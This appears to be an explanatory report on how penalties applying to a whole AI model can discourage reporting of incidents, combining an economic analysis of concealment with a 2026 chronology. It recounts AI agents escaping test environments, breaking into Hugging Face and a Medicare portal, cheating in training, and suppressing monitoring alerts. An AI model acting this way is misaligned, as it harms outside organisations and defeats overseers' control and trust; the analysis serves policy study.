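# How penalties on a whole AI model can discourage the reporting of misconduct

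## What a model-wide penalty is, and who is in a position to report

A model-wide penalty is a sanction that applies to every running copy of an AI model because of what one or some of those copies did. A regulator might order the developer to take the model off the market, or the developer might switch the model off or restrict who may use it. Such penalties are a kind of collective sanction, which penalises all members of a group for the conduct of one or some. The people best placed to report misconduct are often among those a collective sanction would penalise. With AI, this problem may arise for both the developer and the copies. A developer that discloses what its model did may lose the product it sells, and a copy that discloses what another copy did may bring the sanction on itself. Companies respond to such losses, but it is an open question whether AI copies do.

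### Models, weights and instances

A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. A developer can run any number of copies from the same weights. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). One instance may be sorting a customer's invoices while another probes a server, with no contact between them.

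An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or broke the limits set for it in a way that could have caused harm. A self-report comes from the party that would bear the penalty, such as a developer reporting its own model. A peer report is made by one member of a group about another member's misconduct. Concealment means knowingly withholding an incident from those entitled to know about it. Underreporting is broader and means that some incidents go unreported, whether because someone hid them, nobody looked for them, or someone classed them as not reportable.

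Instances of a model share weights, so if something in the weights led one instance to break into a server, every other instance has it too and may do the same when given a similar task. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when instances got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced part of this conduct to training. Elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack, and training had then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did later. If so, shutting down only the offending instances would have achieved little, since new instances would start from the same weights.

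One instance's misconduct is evidence about the whole model, but the strength of that evidence depends on how unusual the setting was. The weights make certain conduct possible, and the context strongly affects whether it happens. OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Some instances in the July tests came upon the attack and declined to join it.

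### The case for sanctioning the group

One reason to penalise a whole group when only some of its members offended is that nobody may be able to single out the offender. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that even today what looks like a single agent is often several instances running on different models. It may be possible to identify the model responsible even when there is no useful way to say which instance was. The other reason is that members of a group see one another more closely than any outsider can, so a shared penalty gives them grounds to watch and restrain each other. The article's own remedy, which relies on a related idea, is a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, with property of its own to lose. The article predicts that the AIs in charge would share control only with others that have the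 same goals. Instances of a model cannot choose their companions in this way, because people start them. If a model-wide penalty leads to any policing, the developer is most likely to do it, through training and monitoring. Even in human groups, though, a shared penalty also gives members a reason to keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct once it has happened.

### Measures that exist already

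The European Union has written model-wide measures into law. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only condition is that the step be "necessary and appropriate", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. A request for mitigation measures is milder but has a stricter condition, which is that an official evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission's AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider before making a request, but it doesn't have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and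 close the matter. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

OpenAI acted against its own model without waiting for a regulator. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access the pre-release model involved in the Hugging Face attack. In August, it listed the quarantine of the weights among its responses to the incident. The deactivation applied to the whole model, regardless of what any particular instance had done. The model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company lost a research tool rather than a product. A second model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, had a smaller part in the attack. Its instances reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI did not announce a comparable step against Sol in either post.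 Sol's smaller part may fully explain the difference, but a prototype is also easier to give up than a model with customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and, at the same time, gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that three days later the US Commerce Department imposed national security export controls. The order barred foreign nationals from both products. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone. The Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* described this as the first time, on the available record,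 that a leading AI company had taken a publicly deployed model offline on the US government's instruction.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look small. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, no instance went beyond its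 task unprompted, since people had prompted the model to get round its safeguards. The case still shows how quickly a report about a handful of conversations can lead to the shutdown of every instance of a model.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had chosen not to release GPT‑6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had planned to launch the model in October, and the decision involved no outside incident. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. OpenAI will still build later versions of GPT‑6 on the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive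 behavior*, so the decision removed only one trained version. If a developer can retrain and rename a model, losing "the model" may be a smaller loss than the phrase suggests.

A measure can also affect models other than the one at fault. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. On 23 July two representatives in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. The bill gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

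### Deterrence and precaution

Neither OpenAI nor the Commerce Department presented its measure as a punishment, and the AI Act covers penalties in a separate chapter from Article 93. Punishment and precaution differ in principle. A deterrent penalty discourages others from misconduct by threatening them with consequences, and the threat is credible only if the penalty applies even after the danger has passed. A precautionary withdrawal is meant only to stop further harm, so it is no longer justified once somebody has repaired the fault.

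A rough way to tell a penalty from a precaution is to ask whether the measure would continue after the problem was fixed. The controls on Fable 5 ended after Anthropic installed the new classifier, which is consistent with a precaution. OpenAI's research model is harder to classify. Its instances had broken out of a test environment, so containment is an obvious reason to withdraw access, but OpenAI named no condition for restoring it.

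Observers may also disagree about motive. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, quoted in Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, assumed that the Fable order punished Anthropic and worried about its effect on everyone else. In *Who pulls the plug*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that a federal judge had already found signs of punishment in the government's treatment of Anthropic, though in a separate dispute over a Pentagon directive. The firm added that the Fable order had the same effect on customers outside the United States whatever its motive.

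The reason for a shutdown matters little to anyone deciding whether to report. Suppose a developer discovers that one instance of its model broke into a company's server, and expects that disclosure will take the model off sale for three months. The developer loses the same revenue whether the regulator wants to set an example or is waiting for a patch. An instance, if it weighs such things, also faces the same shutdown either way. A precautionary withdrawal can therefore discourage reports just as a model-wide penalty does, even if the government doesn't want to punish anyone. However, a precautionary withdrawal ends when the fault is fixed, so a developer that can fix it quickly has less to fear from disclosure. Fixing the fault doesn't end a deterrent penalty unless the rules allow it.

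### Who can report

The developer has the widest view because it holds the weights and the logs and can compare thousands of runs, but it finds only the problems it looks for. OpenAI had tools to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it was not running them on the July tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A developer also risks fairly concrete losses in sales, as with Fable 5, and in research time. OpenAI wrote that its response to the attack had brought significant cost and delays to its frontier research.

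An employee has less information, but sometimes gets it earlier. In late May 2026 a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what it implied. OpenAI attributed this to weak procedures for escalating warnings, and its account contains no sign that anyone hid anything. Still, it shows that a few people can be the only ones who know about an incident for weeks. An employee who takes such knowledge outside an AI developer risks their job, as they would at any other company, and one who holds shares also bears part of the loss if the model is taken off the market.

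An instance is the potential reporter closest to the event. Its context contains what it did and, where instances share a channel, what others did, often before any human has read it. It also has the narrowest view, because it cannot access the logs of other runs and may be unable to tell whether somebody authorised what it sees. What it could lose by reporting is the hardest to state. A report might end its own run or lead the developer to retire the whole model, but comparing an instance to an employee does not establish whether it treats either outcome as something to avoid.

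Outsiders can report too, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and they usually have little to lose, although Amazon had some stake as an investor in Anthropic. An instance that reports another instance of the same model has more to lose under a model-wide penalty, because the penalty would also apply to the reporter. This makes its report close to a self-report, even though it is also a peer report about another instance's misconduct.

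## When a developer gains by hiding an incident

A developer's choice is easier to analyse than an instance's, because most of what a developer stands to lose is money. Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. If it reports the incident, it bears a loss L, the total from consequences such as repairs, fines and months without sales. If it says nothing, the incident may still become known, with a detection probability q. The developer then bears L plus a concealment surcharge K, the extra penalty for having hidden the incident. If the incident never becomes known, the developer loses nothing.

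Silence therefore costs q(L + K) on average, while reporting costs L. A developer that cares only about expected cost will report when

L < q(L + K)

Subtracting qL from both sides gives L(1 − q) < qK, and dividing by q gives

K > L(1 − q)/q

Compared with reporting, silence saves the developer L with probability 1 − q and loses it an extra K with probability q. If q is 0.2, silence is worse on average only when K exceeds 4L. The surcharge would have to be more than $40 million for an incident that calls for a $10 million repair, and more than $2 billion if the developer would lose a model worth $500 million.

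| Chance that a hidden incident comes to light (q) | Surcharge needed, as a multiple of L | If L is $10 million | If L is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | $90 million | $4.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 4 | $40 million | $2 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 | $10 million | $500 million |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | $1.1 million | $56 million |

A regulator won't withdraw a model after every incident, so L is an average over the possible outcomes. If there is a one in ten chance that the developer will lose its $500 million model after disclosure, the expected loss is $50 million, and the surcharge needed at q = 0.2 falls to $200 million.

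### How large the fines are

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report certain serious incidents to a state office. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation for large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) that fail to report. If that fine were the whole surcharge for hiding an incident, reporting a $10 million problem would pay only if the chance of detection were above 91%. If reporting would cost the developer a $500 million model, the chance would have to be above 99.8%.

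Amendments cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. With a $10 million fine, the thresholds would have been 50% for the repair and 98% for the model. The cut made a large difference for incidents that are cheap to repair and very little for the loss of a model, where either fine is far too small. A cover-up can also involve more than one violation, because the law separately penalises false statements about risk and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, but three violations at the maximum would cost only $3 million.

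However, a report under this law may not cost the developer much either. Reports are exempt from California's public records act, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office receiving them lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. If a report costs $200,000 in staff time and has no other consequences, a $1 million fine is enough to remove the gain from hiding the incident, even at q = 0.2. A low cap on fines can therefore work as long as reports have few consequences, but it would stop working if a report put the whole model at risk.

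### Charging less for a report

A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering the penalty for those who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction has to be. In their theory, a violator who keeps quiet pays a sanction s with probability p, and one who confesses pays a smaller sanction r for certain. The violator confesses if r is no more than ps, assuming that an indifferent violator tells the truth. This is the same rule as the inequality above, with r as L, p as q and s as L + K.

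One solution is to charge a developer that reports its own incident the expected penalty for hiding it. If a hidden incident would bring a $500 million penalty when discovered, and the chance of discovery is 20%, a developer that reports should pay $100 million. This 80% discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer's expected loss is $100 million either way. The regulator saves the cost of investigating developers that report. A developer that dislikes risk also benefits, since it replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

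Kaplow and Shavell set the sanction for silence at the highest feasible level, which may be everything the violator owns, and this also limits what a surcharge can achieve. A developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so if the chance of discovery is q = 0.2, it has no financial reason to report anything that would cost it more than $400 million. At that q, if one model accounts for more than a fifth of a company's worth, no fine the company can pay will give it a financial reason to disclose an incident that would certainly end that model.

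A regulator can easily reduce a fine for a developer that reports its own incident. It is harder to be lenient about taking a dangerous model off the market, because the model is just as dangerous when its developer was the one to report it. Any safe harbour for developers has to deal with this difficulty.

Even for ordinary fines, Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered for self-reporting were often too small in practice. They also noted that some violators know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. A regulator that sets its discount for an average incident, where the chance of detection q is 0.5, will still get no report from a developer whose incident happened inside a closed test, where q is 0.05. The developers that do report will tend to be those that expected to be caught anyway.

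### Reasons not to look

A developer can also choose how hard to look for incidents it doesn't yet know about. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that a penalty on the company can discourage it from looking. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Both works concern strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring staff deters some wrongs, which lowers the company's expected penalties, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the wrongs that still happen, which raises those penalties.

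In a numerical example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees commit a wrong if the company doesn't monitor them. Each wrong has a one in five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is better off not monitoring, and a larger fine increases the difference.

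Under a model-wide penalty, the developer's risk depends on the chance that at least one incident is detected, because a developer can lose a given model only once. With Arlen and Kraakman's numbers, and assuming that each detection is independent of the others, that chance is 67% without monitoring and 88% with it, so the developer still does better by not monitoring. If monitoring cut the number of incidents from five to one, though, the chance would fall to 50%, and monitoring could leave the developer better off.

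A cut that large is more plausible for AI than for a workforce. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a company may have good reason to monitor when catching a wrongdoer also stops further wrongs. An employer has to deal with its staff one at a time, but a developer that finds a fault in its model's weights may be able to correct every instance at once by retraining the model. Developers should therefore have the strongest incentive to look away from faults they doubt they can fix.

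A high surcharge for concealment can make this problem worse. In the example of the $500 million model with q at 0.2, a developer that never investigates has concealed nothing, so it faces no surcharge and expects to lose $100 million. If it investigates and finds an incident, a surcharge of more than $2 billion will lead it to report and lose the full $500 million. The surcharge encourages the developer to report incidents it already knows about, but it also means that finding one raises the developer's expected loss by $400 million. Better monitoring may be worth that much if it prevents a disaster, but the developer has to weigh that benefit against the added loss.

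Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer liability that depends on whether the company monitored and reported properly. If it did, it escapes the penalty or pays a reduced one. This removes the company's reason to avoid looking for misconduct, provided that a court can tell what proper monitoring is. They expected courts to find this hardest in industries with no standard monitoring technology, which fairly describes AI development at present.

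A company's promise to report its own wrongdoing may not be believable. The company benefits from announcing the promise, because the announcement may deter its employees. But once a wrong has happened, a report can't prevent it and only adds to the company's liability. A developer that publishes a policy of disclosing incidents faces much the same temptation to hide one after it occurs.

### Underreporting without lies

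A developer that doesn't look for incidents has no known incident to conceal. It may also have ordinary reasons for not looking, such as cost or haste. For example, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it left its monitoring off before the Hugging Face attack to avoid liability. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer was avoiding liability or had ordinary reasons, since incidents go unreported in either case.

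A developer can also underreport incidents by not writing them down. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and hoped companies would contribute their own incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he tried to explain why they had not. A frank written account of an incident helps engineers, but people suing the company may be able to obtain it through the courts. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which don't describe the event as a harm. For example, an engineer might record that an agent used an unexpected network route without anyone recording that it had left its test environment.

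McGregor himself advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is sensible advice for a company and may well get faults repaired, but other developers whose systems have the same fault may never hear about it.

Definitions can have a similar effect. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes that narrowed SB 53 restricted some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. In the version the committee analysed, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose model escaped its controls but injured nobody could truthfully say it had nothing to report in the loss-of-control category. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to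 get round monitoring. It requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and applies only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The narrower definition spares developers and the state many trivial reports, but it also leaves out many near misses, which can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes near misses among the information that developers should share.

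Even if "incident" is defined broadly, the developer usually classifies an event before anyone else sees it. An employee may have to decide whether an agent escaped its limits or somebody set up the test badly, and both descriptions may be partly true. If the first could take the model off the market and the second would lead to a software fix, the employee can choose the second without lying. An extra penalty for concealment has little effect on such choices because it is hard to prove that anyone knowingly hid an incident.

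### Severity and collective scope

The inequality applies to any penalty, whether or not it is collective. A $500 million fine on the developer for one instance's conduct would discourage disclosure as much as losing a $500 million model. Much of the case against model-wide penalties therefore applies to severe penalties in general. Penalizing the whole model does, however, change how L is determined.

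Suppose one copy of a model causes $1 million of damage, and each copy earns the developer $5,000 over the period for which a regulator would withdraw it. Switching off only the offending copy costs the developer $5,000. Withdrawing every copy costs $5 million if 1,000 are in use and $500 million if 100,000 are, even though the damage is the same. At q = 0.2, the surcharge needed to make reporting worthwhile is $20 million with 1,000 copies in use and $2 billion with 100,000.

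Under the usual economic standard, which Arlen and Kraakman describe, the sanction should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that a company bears the full cost of its activities. For $1 million of damage and a one in five chance of detection, the sanction would be $5 million. Withdrawing the popular model costs the developer a hundred times that amount.

A regulator could reasonably reply that it withdraws a model to prevent future harm, not to punish one incident. The other 99,999 copies may have the same fault, so the harm that a withdrawal could prevent also grows with the number of copies. This is a good argument for withdrawing a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the developer any more willing to disclose the danger. The regulator also can't solve this problem simply by reducing the penalty to match the damage already done, because the other copies could still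 cause harm.

The incentive to stay silent is thus strongest for the most widely used models, where a warning would be most valuable. It can also apply to fairly minor incidents if the developer fears that a regulator will respond by withdrawing the model. The incentive is weaker if the developer can quickly release a retrained version, because it then loses less than the full value of the old one. It may also be weaker because a popular model has more users who might notice misconduct, which would raise q. If q were 0.2 for the less popular model and 0.5 for the more popular one, the surcharge needed for the more popular model would be $500 million instead of $2 billion, still 25 times as much as for the less popular model.

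### What makes hiding riskier

The 0.2 for q is only an illustration. The true value for AI incidents is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the incidents that never came to light. It also varies widely between incidents. When an instance attacks another company, the victim has its own logs and its own reasons to investigate. At q = 0.9, deterring concealment of a $500 million problem takes a surcharge of $56 million, which is more than any likely fine under SB 53 but well within what a scandal could cost. When an instance misbehaves inside the developer's own systems, there may be no outside victim to notice.

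Employees can raise q even for internal incidents. Suppose each person who knows about an incident has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. But colleagues don't decide independently. If they share a loyalty to the company, a fear of its managers or a stake in its shares, the true chance could be much lower.

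The law can encourage people inside a company to report misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman mention American statutes that offer cash bounties for information about corporate wrongdoing, and others that make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules, but late amendments removed contractors from that protection. The Institute for Law & AI calls the penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections meagre, at $10,000 per violation.

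The chance of discovery also grows over time. If a developer hides a fault without repairing it, other instances may repeat the misconduct, and each repetition gives somebody another chance to notice. A 20% chance of discovery each year becomes a 67% chance over five years. But the manager who decides to keep quiet may not look that far ahead. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a manager may have retired or changed jobs by the time a wrong is discovered, so the risk to that person can be smaller than the risk to the company.

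Reputation affects both sides of the inequality. Customers may forgive an incident more readily than a cover-up, in which case reputational damage adds to K, possibly far more than any fine. But disclosure is also embarrassing, which adds to L. Avin, Belfield and colleagues argued in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that fear of reputational harm discourages developers from sharing incidents, especially if they can't trust their competitors to do the same. The first developer to disclose its incidents may look like the least safe one, even if its rivals have had just as many.

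Regulators and developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer caught hiding one incident can expect closer scrutiny of every later model. K should include the cost of that scrutiny. If lost trust would cost the developer $3 billion in delays over the following years, then at q = 0.2 it should report an incident even if doing so means losing a $500 million model. But a reputation for candour is hard to earn. Arlen and Kraakman observe that a company can build a reputation for reporting only if others can tell whether it is silent because it found nothing or because it chose not to report. They make this point about a company's own employees, but a regulator that sees only what a developer sends it has the same problem.

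Future trust is also worth more to a developer that expects to stay in business. A large developer with several models in preparation has a lot to lose from a cover-up, even if the fines are trivial. One that is running out of money and depends on a single model has much less to lose, and it couldn't pay a large surcharge anyway.

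## What AI developers have disclosed, and how soon

If developers considered only the expected harm to themselves, they would disclose the incidents that outsiders were likely to discover and keep quiet about the rest. The events of 2026 allow a rough check of this. From July onward, several developers acknowledged that their models had got into outside systems during tests or training. The table lists the main cases in the order the public learned of them, with a dash for each missing date.

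| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or the authorities | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't know who was responsible; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic |
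| Meta: breach linked to security testing | – | – | – | By 11 August, from press reports |
| OpenAI: thousands of posts on a dormant wiki | – | – | – | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Google: breaches during tests | May | – | – | September, from a press report that Google then confirmed |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
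| OpenAI: escape during a training run | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 27 September, from OpenAI |
| Trajectory Labs: probing of Epoch AI's website | 20 October | – | – | By 16 November, from both organisations |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

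According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from a test run on 19 July. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

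Whether OpenAI was slow to tell Hugging Face depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that measured the delay from the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face less than a day after making the connection.

However, OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were breaking the limits of its test environment. On 27 June an alert led its responders to agents using a software package service, Artifactory, as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the same service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported the flaw to its maker on 6 July, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. The public first heard about the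 message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI itself. The company commissioned an outside review from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, but Fortune reported that the company asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the week in which OpenAI discovered and disclosed the attack. The reviewers could therefore say much more about the agents' behavior than about the company's.

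### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took data that wasn't public. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective search of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

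The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29. Late discovery may therefore explain most of the delay, but not the final month or so.

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found it a day and a half later and had confirmed the flaw by 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI hid little in the email, which said that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server and offered a briefing. But OpenAI presented the event as a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. OpenAI had similarly reported a software flaw to Artifactory's maker on 6 July. A company can report a vulnerability promptly and accurately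 without anyone in government realising that an AI system has escaped its limits.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company had found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and was extending the review back to November 2025.

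### Other developers and later incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest incident was at least three months old. Meta's case was public by 11 August, when Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that one outside vendor was linked to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If a vendor's test set-up left a path to the internet, the fault lay partly outside the model's weights, and withdrawing the model would leave that path open for the next one.

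Outsiders sometimes disclosed incidents before the developers did. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Google confirmed its May breaches only after a press report. Reuters found that AI firms had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Hindustan Times).

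On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The training-run escape to a public chatbot happened four days later. California's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the escape within a week. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

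The October incident at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark, involved a customer rather than a developer. Trajectory Labs had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and about 40 of them began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials. Epoch noticed, and both organisations published accounts, which the press covered on 16 November, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch couldn't confirm this independently. A customer like Trajectory Labs can report a model's misconduct without risking a product of its own.

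### What developers had to report

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026; first published by Lawfare, republished by the Institute for Law & AI) concluded that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not meet the definition.

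Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category, deceiving the developer, could apply. That category excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might count as deception, because the models had got past their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. One could also argue that they had simply used every available means to solve the task, and it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk requirement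 was the hardest to meet. Almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the possible stakes a little, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited costs is far less serious than mass casualties.

A duty to report would not have produced much information in any case. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. They also object that, under the laws' definition, a developer has to settle questions such as whether a model was deceptive or an incident pointed to catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report, when answering them often takes an investigation.

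The deadlines and fines vary more than the definition, which California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to any of the 2026 incidents.

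The EU's rules are considerably more demanding. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories should do so. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, they report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. A fine that large could give a developer reason to report even if it expects to lose a valuable model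 by doing so.

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 15 days of when its staff documented it, the company would have been at least two weeks late.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish regular reports on misuse, but those cover what criminals and foreign states do with a model. Such reports make the developer look vigilant, whereas reporting that its own model broke into a hospital database would make it look careless. No company had said publicly when it would publish a report of that second kind. OpenAI released a *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 with a section on external reporting, but in September it still wrote that it was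 "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

### Official inquiries

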